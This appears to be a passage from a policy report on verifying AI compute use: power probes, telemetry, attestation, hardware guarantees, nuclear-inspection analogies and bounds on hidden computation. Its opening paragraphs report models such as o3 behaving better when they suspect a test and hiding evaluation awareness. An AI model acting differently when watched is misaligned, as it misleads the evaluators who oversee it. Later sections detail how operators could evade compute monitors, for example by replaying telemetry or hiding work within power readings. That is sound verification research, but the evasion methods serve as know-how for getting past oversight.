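An accelerator also constantly measures its own power draw, temperature and clock speed, and software passes these figures on as telemetry. Engineers can reasonably rely on telemetry in ordinary work, since nobody gains much by falsifying it. In verification, though, the party that controls the machine may be the one under suspicion. Telemetry can mislead even an honest developer if an intruder has taken over the server.

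Much of the evidence about an AI model's safety also comes from the model itself, in what it writes when someone tests it. This includes its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Recent models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A test that o3 recognises will therefore probably make it look better behaved than it is.

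Evaluators also cannot count on a model to write down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model stated. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access to models' internals. That would make them less dependent on what the model writes but more dependent on the developer, which has to provide the access. A power meter reading does not depend on what the model writes or on the developer giving access to its internals, but it cannot show whether the model would deceive anyone.

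### On-chip counters and a clamp on the cable

There are two ways to read the current that a chip draws, and the usual one depends much more on trusting the operator. It uses NVML, Nvidia's software for monitoring its GPUs, through which a program on the server reads a power figure that the chip updates some tens of times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator controls the software that reads these figures. The operator could invent them, or record the figures from a permitted job and replay them while a hidden job runs. Better analysis would not expose a replay, because the figures are real readings from another time.

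Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. The probe is a coil that picks up the changing magnetic field around a wire. Its signal did not pass through the chip or any software on the server. It went to an oscilloscope that took 10 million samples a second. In a real inspection, the auditor would own both instruments. To change the reading, an operator would have to change the current, which would require changing the computation.

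The probe gives one signal, while NVML gives several. It also responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, not to a steady current, so it cannot measure the chip's total power use. Even though the probe is independent, the verifier would need a different kind of meter to check a claim about the amount of computation.

An independent reading is also harder to obtain. A verifier can collect telemetry with just a login, but using a probe requires physical access to the machine and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably constant on-site monitoring. Their experiment avoided these difficulties because the H200 was hosted by Amodo Design, a firm that rents out GPUs fitted with instruments for research, and nobody was trying to interfere with the probe.

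### Four conditions for independence

The comparison suggests one condition for an independent reading, and the practical difficulties suggest three more:

1. The signal reaches the verifier without passing through silicon or software that the operator controls.
2. The sensor is authentic and stays in trusted custody.
3. No path goes round the sensor.
4. The verifier does not compare the reading with a baseline that the operator supplied unchecked.

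The clamp meets the first condition, unlike the on-chip counter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) list other sensors that would meet it, including a meter on the power feed and an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. They add that a verifier could rely on telemetry only with tamper-resistant ways of reading it, which do not yet exist. Location checks meet the condition only partly, because the verifier times the reply but the operator's chip holds the identifying key.

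Kimpson and colleagues formally assume that nobody can forge the power trace. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) likewise assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. Both assumptions about custody are reasonable in studies of what a signal can show, but at a real site somebody has to make them true, which is hard.

Inspectors of nuclear material use tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras for this purpose, and most data centres already have the cameras. Seals are imperfect, and people have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War designs. But if each accelerator has its own sealed probe, an operator has to defeat many seals to hide a large training run. Suppose an operator has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 probes. An inspector who examines 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of those, assuming that the inspector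 recognises tampering on sight. If the operator has tampered with only 10, the chance falls to 3 per cent, but 10 chips are little use for a large training run. With one meter on the building's main supply, there is only one device to guard, but an operator that defeats it hides the whole building's power use.

Kimpson's own experiment falls slightly short of the third condition. The probe sat on the GPU's auxiliary power cable, so it missed the current that the GPU also draws through the slot connecting it to the server. A second sensor might measure that current. A meter on a building's supply line would similarly miss power from a generator, a battery or a second feed on the operator's side of the meter. The meter's readings won't reveal these sources, so someone has to inspect the wiring.

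The baseline is the power that the declared work should have drawn. If the operator provides that figure, the verifier is relying on a report again. Kimpson found that an operator who secretly trains a model while the verifier records the baseline can blind the monitor without setting off an alarm, so the verifier has to witness the recording. Kimpson and colleagues also have to assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. An operator could declare a large inference job, skip most of it and use the electricity for training. To rule that out, the verifier needs separate evidence of the declared work, for example from re-executing a sample of it.

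### Attestation and trusted execution environments

Fitting and guarding a probe on every accelerator would be laborious. Attestation is an attempt to make the machine's own reports trustworthy instead. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works. Simplified, the procedure has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, which vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
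2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip replies with a signed report containing the hashes and that number, so the operator cannot send an old report instead.
4. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the hashes with those of software it has already reviewed.

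A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects software while it runs. The chip isolates a region of memory and encrypts what it stores there, using a key that no software can read. The operator still runs the machine but sees only encrypted data. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs of this kind, meant to prove to users that the company cannot read their messages to an AI model. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that every request to a model passes through a safety filter, without reading any of the requests.

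Attestation that worked perfectly would give a verifier far more information than a power meter could, including which program ran. But no law of physics prevents a false attestation in the way that one prevents a signal from travelling faster than light. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report about software that never ran, even without the chip. The manufacturers create the keys and issue the certificates, so the verifier has to trust them to be honest and to keep secrets.

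The chip also has to keep its key secret from whoever possesses the chip. In 2025, researchers broke attestation on machines they had physical access to. Intel and AMD responded that such attacks were outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and worries about a dishonest administrator, but in verification the party under suspicion may own the building and have physical access to the machines.

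Even with sound keys, the hashes used in attestation may leave out a setting that changes what the software does. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it identified such omissions as an important source of weaknesses.

An operator may also be able to bypass the attested software by starting a second virtual machine, a self-contained environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same hardware. A TEE's attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, where the operator diverts 1 per cent of the capacity to undeclared work. In just under four months, the hidden work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and every attestation the auditor received in that time could be accurate.

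These weaknesses matter less when a domestic regulator is checking a company. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that TEEs may be secure enough for this purpose, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For verification between states, they see TEEs as a stopgap until more trustworthy hardware exists.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

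Petrie and Aarne describe hardware called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The processor's design would be public so that outsiders could look for hidden functions.

Suppose two governments agree to limit training runs to 10^25 operations. They send the rule to the guarantee processors as an update, which the processors accept only if the parties named in advance have approved it. The processors then count the operations as the accelerators train. If the run stays under the limit, the processors sign a certificate that reveals nothing else about the model. The governments can later change the rule by sending another update, without anyone having to replace the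 hardware.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps because it sits in a replacement network card. The certificate then does not depend on what the accelerator reports about itself. The processor could also refuse to pass the data on, which would let it restrict the accelerator as well as check it.

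How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the operator promises. If the operator only needs to prove what its accelerators did last year, tamper evidence is enough, since an inspector can see the damage afterwards. A promise about future use requires a stronger enclosure, because the operator might decide to break the agreement openly. The enclosure would then have to disable the accelerator before anyone could bypass the guarantee processor.

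Such enclosures exist for small security devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and they were unsure whether even those would withstand an attack by a state. O'Gara and colleagues listed tamper protection as an open problem, and the large amount of heat that accelerators give off makes it harder.

Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction. They estimated that, once the manufacturer began serious work, guarantee processors built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier development. Adding the processors to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker might find them easier to detach.

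A flexHEG satisfies the first condition better than ordinary attestation, because the guarantee processor need not come from the company that made the accelerator. But it is still a chip with a secret key, and someone has to design, manufacture and protect it.

### China, Nvidia and the H20

Critics can fairly object that all these methods only move trust, because a verifier that no longer relies on the developer has to rely on a chip maker, a sensor supplier or a team of inspectors. Gloria Z concedes that TEEs only shift trust to the companies that sell the hardware unless outsiders can audit it. If an auditor is allowed into the factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor.

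A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly this can become a political problem. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company was about to resume selling in China after the US government lifted a block. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded supporting documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. In a statement to the Associated Press, carried by CTV News, Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

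The feature that alarmed the Chinese regulator closely resembles the location check that American lawmakers want as a safeguard. Chinese officials may see such a check as surveillance, even if it does exactly what its designers say. To them, Nvidia's denial is another report from a company with a stake in the matter.

The denial would also be extremely hard to check. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious function by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably not reveal it. Publishing the design would help, but a published design can also contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National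 Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way.

The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on who is checking whom. A regulator in Brazil checking a local data centre might reasonably accept Nvidia's attestations, because Nvidia would be risking its reputation for little gain if it helped a customer cheat. For that regulator, trusting Nvidia instead of the operator is a real improvement. It may be no improvement for China, which could not accept the same attestations as proof of what an American laboratory was doing.

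### Dividing trust between rivals

If no supplier is acceptable to both sides, each side can use its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the accelerator if their outputs differ. To forge a result, an operator would have to compromise both processors. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the pair, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra hardware might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

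Redundancy of this kind makes forgery harder but sabotage easier, since either bloc could shut down the accelerator by making its own processor give a different output. With three processors and a majority vote, one rogue device could neither forge a result nor force a shutdown, but the parties would need a third supplier that both accept. The mechanism that compares the outputs also needs protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. If the two blocs' processors contain parts from the same factory, one hidden flaw could compromise both.

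Some parts can be simple enough for both sides to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for an agreement between rival states, relies on such parts to control where data goes. A fibre splitter, for instance, can consist of glass strands fused together, so that light entering one strand leaves by two. If the verifier's device sends its results through a splitter, the operator receives an exact copy of everything that leaves the building. A data diode allows signals to pass in only one direction. Neither part contains any logic that could hide a malicious function. If an inspector is suspicious, the operator can fit a replacement while a laboratory takes the original apart.

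Simple parts can copy and route data, but they cannot analyse it. To analyse it, the draft gives each side its own computer and releases a result only if the two computers agree. The sides therefore don't need a chip they both trust, but each still needs a computer that the other cannot subvert.

Both approaches fail if somebody can secretly rewire the installation, so the draft also requires guarded sites. Cameras and guards would monitor who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors would check the cabling and remove parts at random. The guards could be bribed or threatened, so the draft suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. According to the draft, seals and tamper-resistant chips are unlikely to replace guards in the foreseeable future.

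These replies weaken the objection considerably. Instead of misleading an auditor, a cheat would have to corrupt devices from rival suppliers, get past the guards and avoid random inspections without anyone noticing. But the replies describe a design that rivals have not yet tried to break in a working data centre.

### What the inspector and the host each need to believe

Nuclear arms control has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real one. A radiation detector could help, because the materials in a warhead emit characteristic gamma rays and neutrons, but a full reading would also reveal secrets about the design. The two sides therefore need an instrument that the inspector trusts to be accurate and the host trusts to reveal only whether the warhead is real.

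An information barrier is meant to satisfy both. It sits between the detector and the inspector, processes the measurement inside a sealed box and displays only the answer to an agreed question, typically as a red or green light. The question may be whether the object has a certain attribute, such as more than a set mass of plutonium, or whether it matches a template, a stored reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

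The barrier makes the trust problem harder in one respect. If the host built the box, it might show green whatever it measures. If the inspector built it, it might secretly record the design. The inspector cannot take the box home to examine it after the measurement, because it may contain the host's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that after three decades of research, arms control specialists have built mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. That is discouraging for a guarantee processor that must analyse the training of a large AI model, and it explains why the draft avoids shared chips.

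Templates, too, depend on an authentic baseline. A host that passes off a fake as the reference warhead can get every later fake approved. Kimpson draws a parallel with recordings of a GPU's permitted work, where it is also hard to show that the reference is authentic.

The host's concern about revealing secrets also applies to AI, even when the instrument is only a clamp that measures current in a cable. Researchers have used physical emissions from GPUs to reconstruct the structure of neural networks and even their weights, so an operator may object to an inspector taking away current readings made millions of times per second. An information barrier could keep the readings in the building and release only a verdict, but it would need a processor that both sides would have to trust.

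For some purposes, a simpler barrier might be enough, such as an analogue filter that removes the faster variations and that both sides could inspect. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate of their recordings 256-fold, to about 39,000 samples a second, and could still identify the type of work almost as well. Their experiment did not address how much a rival could still learn from the filtered signal.

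Even a red or green light can leak information, because a malicious device can give a wrong answer on purpose, and each deliberate fault sends its owner one bit. The working draft therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

Most nuclear inspection does not involve warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it does not base its conclusions on one perfectly independent instrument. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares three kinds of information: what a state declares, what the agency's inspectors collect, and what it learns from other sources, including news reports, scientific papers and other states. A state has to list all the nuclear material at a facility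 by type, quantity and location, and the agency compares the list with its own findings. Reports are useful in this system because the agency can check them against other evidence.

Krawec considers a similar inventory of data-centre hardware sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. An inspector who doubts last year's figure for a plutonium stock can often measure the stock again. Even with a hardware inventory, an inspector could recount the accelerators but not remeasure the computation they did last March, because it left no material to weigh. If the verifier's meter was disconnected for a week that month, inspecting the meter later cannot recover the missing readings.

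## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Suppose a verifier's meter meets all four conditions for independence. It records every joule the machine uses, nobody can tamper with it, and it makes no errors. The verifier then knows exactly how much energy the machine used. But a claim about the amount of computation is about the number of operations, and how many operations the machine performs per joule depends on the operator's choices.

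In a paper from October 2026, revised in November, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation this uncertainty could hide. They assume that the operator arranges the work so that the meter reading looks normal, so their result tests premise 3 for claims about amount.

### What an operation costs

A chip handles bits as small electric charges, and every change from 0 to 1 or back costs a little energy. One operation on an accelerator costs roughly a picojoule, which is a trillionth of a joule. A chip that performs 250 trillion operations per second at that price draws 250 watts for the arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues write its total power as

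P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power that goes into cooling, idling and leakage through transistors.

The energy per operation, r, depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage. The operator controls all four, and the verifier can't determine any of them from a power meter. The verifier therefore can't get the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead from the measured energy and dividing by r.

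Number format makes the most difference to the energy used per operation. On an A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on 32-bit numbers took 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a recent Nvidia chip drew about 46 watts when multiplying 8-bit numbers but only 16.75 watts when multiplying 4-bit numbers. An operator can also get the same result with less energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that assembling a large 32-bit matrix product from 16-bit multiplications was about 40 per cent more energy-efficient than computing it directly.

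A chip's power draw depends partly on the numbers it processes, because they determine how many bits change from one operation to the next. If a chip multiplies only zeros, few bits change, whereas a suitable alternating pattern changes every input bit each time. In a circuit simulation, *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020) found a strong linear relation between these changes and energy use. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, tested matrices of the same size on an A100. The chip drew 67 per cent more power on average with random values than with fixed ones, according to a review of such measurements in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues found a factor of 1.88 between the values that used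 the least power and those that used the most.

Fetching a number can take far more energy than computing with it. For Nvidia's H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from the accelerator's main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations. The large matrix multiplications that Kimpson and colleagues tested reuse each number so often that where it was stored changed the energy per operation by only 4 per cent. But when a chip generates text for one user at a time, it uses each parameter it fetches for only two operations. On the H100 figures, the fetching alone would take about 93 picojoules per operation, and sharing each fetch among a hundred users would cut that to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues expect storage location to matter more for work that depends heavily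 on memory, but they did not measure any such work.

The energy of each bit change also rises with the square of the voltage, and a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated from typical voltages that this effect changes the energy by about 1.5×. Across the three factors they could vary, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules.

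Engineers who know exactly what a chip is running can predict its energy use much more accurately than this range suggests. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, built a model of Nvidia's B200 whose predictions were off by 0.69 per cent on average. Assuming a fixed energy per operation instead gave an average error of 5.9 per cent and a maximum of 25 per cent. But the accurate model needs counts of memory traffic and other events from the chip's own counters. In verification, the operator's hardware would report those counts.

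Liu and colleagues also give an example of a chip doing different amounts of work at the same power reading. Heavy matrix multiplication pushes a B200 to its limit of about 1,000 watts, and the chip then slows its clock to stay within that limit. For one such multiplication, their program moved less data than the best program in Nvidia's library, so it used 5.6 per cent less energy and ran about 5 per cent faster. A meter would read about 1,000 watts with either program.

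### Leftover energy and leftover time

An operator who wants to hide work needs spare energy and spare time on the machine. Kimpson and colleagues calculate a limit from each.

Suppose the operator declares D operations, and the verifier knows that each needs between L and H joules, depending on the values, location and voltage. The verifier knows the overhead energy only within a range of width U. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier must accept any reading up to the most that honest work could use, which is D × H joules plus the highest overhead.

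A dishonest operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at L joules per operation, and keeps the overhead at its lowest. This frees (H − L) × D joules from the declared work and U joules from the overhead. If a hidden operation costs at least K joules, the number of hidden operations X satisfies

X ≤ [(H − L) × D + U] / K.

The more honest work the operator declares, the more energy there is to spare. But declared work also takes time, which gives the second limit. Let M be the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format, and let h = D/M be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. At most a share 1 − h of the time is left. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, then

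X ≤ (1 − h) × γ × M.

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot exclude, divided by M. Dividing both limits by M and taking the smaller gives

β(h) = the smaller of s × h + b and (1 − h) × γ,

where s = (H − L)/K and b = U/(K × M). The energy limit rises with the declared share h and the time limit falls, so the worst case for the verifier is where they meet:

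h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), β = γ × (s + b)/(s + γ).

These formulas do not cover an operator who skips part of the declared work. If the declaration is true and the declared work uses full capacity, h is 1 and no time is left for hidden computation, so β is zero.

### The figures for one A100

Kimpson and colleagues considered an operator who declares 16-bit work and hides 8-bit work. They assumed that the verifier can check the format of the declared work.

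| Quantity | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, L to H | 16-bit matrix multiplications with different values and data locations | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Energy per hidden operation, K | Extra energy used when 8-bit multiplications of zeros joined a fixed job | 0.51 picojoules |
| Uncertainty in overhead | Readings with the card idle, from cold to just after heavy work, plus a 5 per cent tolerance | 41.2 watts |
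| Capacity in the declared format | Nvidia's published 16-bit peak | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Format ratio, γ | Published 8-bit peak divided by the 16-bit peak | 2 |

The 0.51 picojoules for a hidden operation is lower than the 0.786 measured for 8-bit zeros in the wider sweep because it leaves out overhead, the power the machine draws with or without the extra operation. To isolate the energy an extra operation adds, the team ran a fixed 16-bit job in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of 8-bit work and measured how much the energy rose per added operation. They got 0.53 picojoules and used 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

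The table gives

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

with the declared work using 42 per cent of capacity.

In one second at that level, the declared work is about 131 trillion operations. An honest run could use 287 joules, but the operator can do the same work with 144, which saves 143 joules. Keeping the overhead low saves another 41 joules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the 184 joules saved are enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations. The declared work leaves 58 per cent of the second free, which is just long enough to run them at the 8-bit speed of 624 trillion per second.

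The hidden work is 1.16 times M, the machine's capacity, which is possible because M counts 16-bit operations and the A100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. An 8-bit operation is less useful for many purposes, but a legal threshold may not distinguish between formats. Executive Order 14110, a US order since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

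If the hidden work is also 16-bit, it has no speed advantage (γ = 1), each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules, and the worst-case β falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider 16-bit work a reasonable assumption for an operator training a frontier model, because they do not think 8-bit training would produce one. Even for 8-bit work, the published peak speeds favour the operator. The team's own programs ran 8-bit work only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and using those measured speeds would lower β from 1.16 to 0.91.

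### Two jobs with the same energy

The derivation doesn't guarantee that an operator can simultaneously do the declared work with the least possible power, keep overhead at its minimum and run the hidden work that uses the least power. The true ambiguity might therefore be smaller than 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues tried to cheat to find out how much of it an operator could exploit in practice.

The experiment compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run performed a set number of 16-bit multiplications on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled. The dishonest run performed the same number of multiplications on numbers that take less energy and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. The dishonest run passed if it used no more energy than the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations.

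With the declared work at 10 per cent of the machine's capacity, the team hid work equal to 0.19 of capacity, and the energy used in the two runs differed by only 0.9 per cent. With the declared work at 21.6 per cent, they hid 0.41 of capacity, the most they could get past the test. The repetition that used the most energy was less than 1 per cent below the alarm level. When they declared more than about 24 per cent, their programs could not finish both jobs in ten seconds. A faster attack might hide more, so the worst-case ambiguity for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

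The hidden operations in this test used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The experiment therefore shows that the power reading is ambiguous, but nobody used the hidden operations to train a useful model.

Watching for a month instead of ten seconds would not remove this kind of ambiguity. Random errors in a meter average out over time, but an operator can keep choosing numbers that take less power to process.

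### Adding information and assumptions

A verifier who knows more than the total energy can lower the bound. Kimpson and colleagues consider a series of additions to what the verifier knows, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Addition | What it depends on | β |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter and check of the declared format | A capability, plus the assumption that the declared work ran | 1.16 |
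| Observation of the clock and data location | A capability that no verifier yet has | Not calculated |
| Re-execution of the declared work | A capability, plus an assumed difference between the two sets of hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work limited to two measured transformer blocks | An assumption about the operator | 0.071 |
| Overhead limited to that of a card in use | An assumption about the machine's state | 0.059 |

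Re-execution lets the verifier run the declared work on other hardware and measure the energy it uses per operation, instead of allowing for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The two sets of hardware will differ slightly. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation. If the verifier's accelerators came from another manufacturer and the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

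The comparison is useful only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the operator can run the work at a lower voltage, use less energy than the verifier's copy and use the saved energy for hidden work. If the verifier re-executes the work without knowing the clock speed, β stays at about 1. No deployable method of observing the clock speed exists, so 0.34 and the lower figures describe what a future verifier might achieve.

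The next step reduces β almost fivefold by assuming that the hidden work is useful. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but achieves nothing, so a verifier may reasonably worry only about useful computation. As an example of useful computation, Kimpson and colleagues measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They converted most of the layer's arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. It consumed 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation in its two configurations, and they used 2.53 for the bound.

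Excluding zeros is reasonable, but an operator might find useful work that uses less energy than these blocks. Running models with many zero parameters is one obvious candidate, because multiplying matrices that were half zeros took less energy in the team's tests than multiplying dense ones. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that 2.53 picojoules is a minimum for all useful work.

Under this assumption, even without re-execution, replacing 0.51 with 2.53 in the original calculation gives a β of about 0.40. The demonstrated 0.41 does not contradict this, because its hidden operations each used much less energy. A good argument for a minimum energy per useful operation would therefore help a verifier nearly as much as re-execution at a known clock.

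The last step narrows the range for overhead, which originally included a cold card that had not yet started any work and drew as little as 62.9 watts. A card working throughout the period cannot be in that state, so the cold states can be left out. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and brings β to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would halve β to 0.030.

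### From one chip to a data centre

Every measurement behind these figures comes from one model of GPU, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues took the 5 per cent tolerance from the documentation of much older chips. A verifier's meter on the power feed would need its own calibration. It would also register electricity used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty in the overhead and raise β.

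Voltage is a more serious gap. The clock varied by only about 3 per cent either way during the main measurements, so the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules includes almost none of the factor of 1.5 that voltage might add. The figure of 1.16 may understate how much work an operator who can choose the clock speed could hide.

The format ratio may also differ on newer chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) describes built-in support for 4-bit and 6-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 lacks. If the hidden work could run four times as fast as the declared work and everything else stayed the same, β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. A format with fewer bits would probably also use less energy per hidden operation, which would raise β further.

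Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy over a period. A verifier could also use the way power rises and falls from moment to moment. Real hardware can change its power draw only so quickly, and this limit might rule out some of the hidden work that the total allows.

They also offer no version of the bound for a whole facility, because an operator with many chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them. As a rough guide to scale, if the single-chip figures did apply to each of 10,000 A100s and hidden work were limited to 16-bit numbers, a β of 0.66 would allow 10^25 hidden operations, the European threshold, in about 56 days. Re-execution at a known clock would lower β to 0.23 and extend this to about 160 days. Useful training would probably take longer, since both figures assume that each hidden operation uses only as much energy as multiplying by zero.

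All these calculations assume that the meter is accurate and that nobody has tampered with it. Even then, an independent reading can be consistent with very different amounts of computation. To narrow the range, the verifier needs other facts, above all the clock speed, and has to check whether those facts also come from an independent source.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could sign a report of it, which would bring back the weaknesses of attestation. The facility could adopt a policy of locking its clocks, but somebody would have to check that it had. Finally, an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio waves that a circuit emits at its clock frequency. On known hardware the clock speed also determines the voltage, so one more sensor outside the operator's control could supply both. Researchers have already measured magnetic signals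 from the power circuits of GPUs, but a verifier cannot yet use such signals to read the clock.

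## Telling training from other work by its power draw

An operator can hide a lot of computation within a total energy reading, as the A100 figures showed. But a chip's power draw also varies from moment to moment, and training produces a pattern that inference usually does not. To check a claim about the kind of work done, such as "these accelerators did only inference in March", a verifier can look for that pattern and ignore the total. Researchers tested this idea in four studies in 2026. In each, they also tried to disguise training, as an operator might, so the results bear directly on premise 3.

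### Why training has a rhythm

In every training step, the chips first run the model on a batch of text (the forward pass). They then work out how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), which takes about twice as many operations. Finally, they update the parameters, which mostly involves reading from and writing to memory and so draws less power than the two passes. Chips that share a training run also have to exchange their corrections to the parameters at each step, and they do little else while they wait for one another.

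In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle almost in unison. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 while they communicate. Swings this large can damage generators and transformers, so much of the research on power swings comes from electrical engineers.

Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and a server adds new requests to its batch and drops finished ones at every step. The server's power draw still fluctuates, but at many frequencies at once.

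Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model has to generate answers before it can be trained on their scores. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating answers took 49 per cent of the average training step in one test and 58 per cent in another with longer reasoning. Some systems run the generation and the parameter updates on separate groups of chips, according to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026). A meter on the generating group would correctly show inference, even though that inference served only to train a model. An agreement that restricts training but permits inference therefore needs a rule for how to count such work.

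### Learning from labelled examples

The usual way to recognise training is to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings of training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one using nine measurements that Nvidia's chips report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. One reading a second is too slow to trace a one-second cycle, so the classifier also uses slower patterns, such as how power and memory use change together.

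Of the 1,404 runs collected on nine GPU models, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and it mistook non-training work for training 3.06 per cent of the time.

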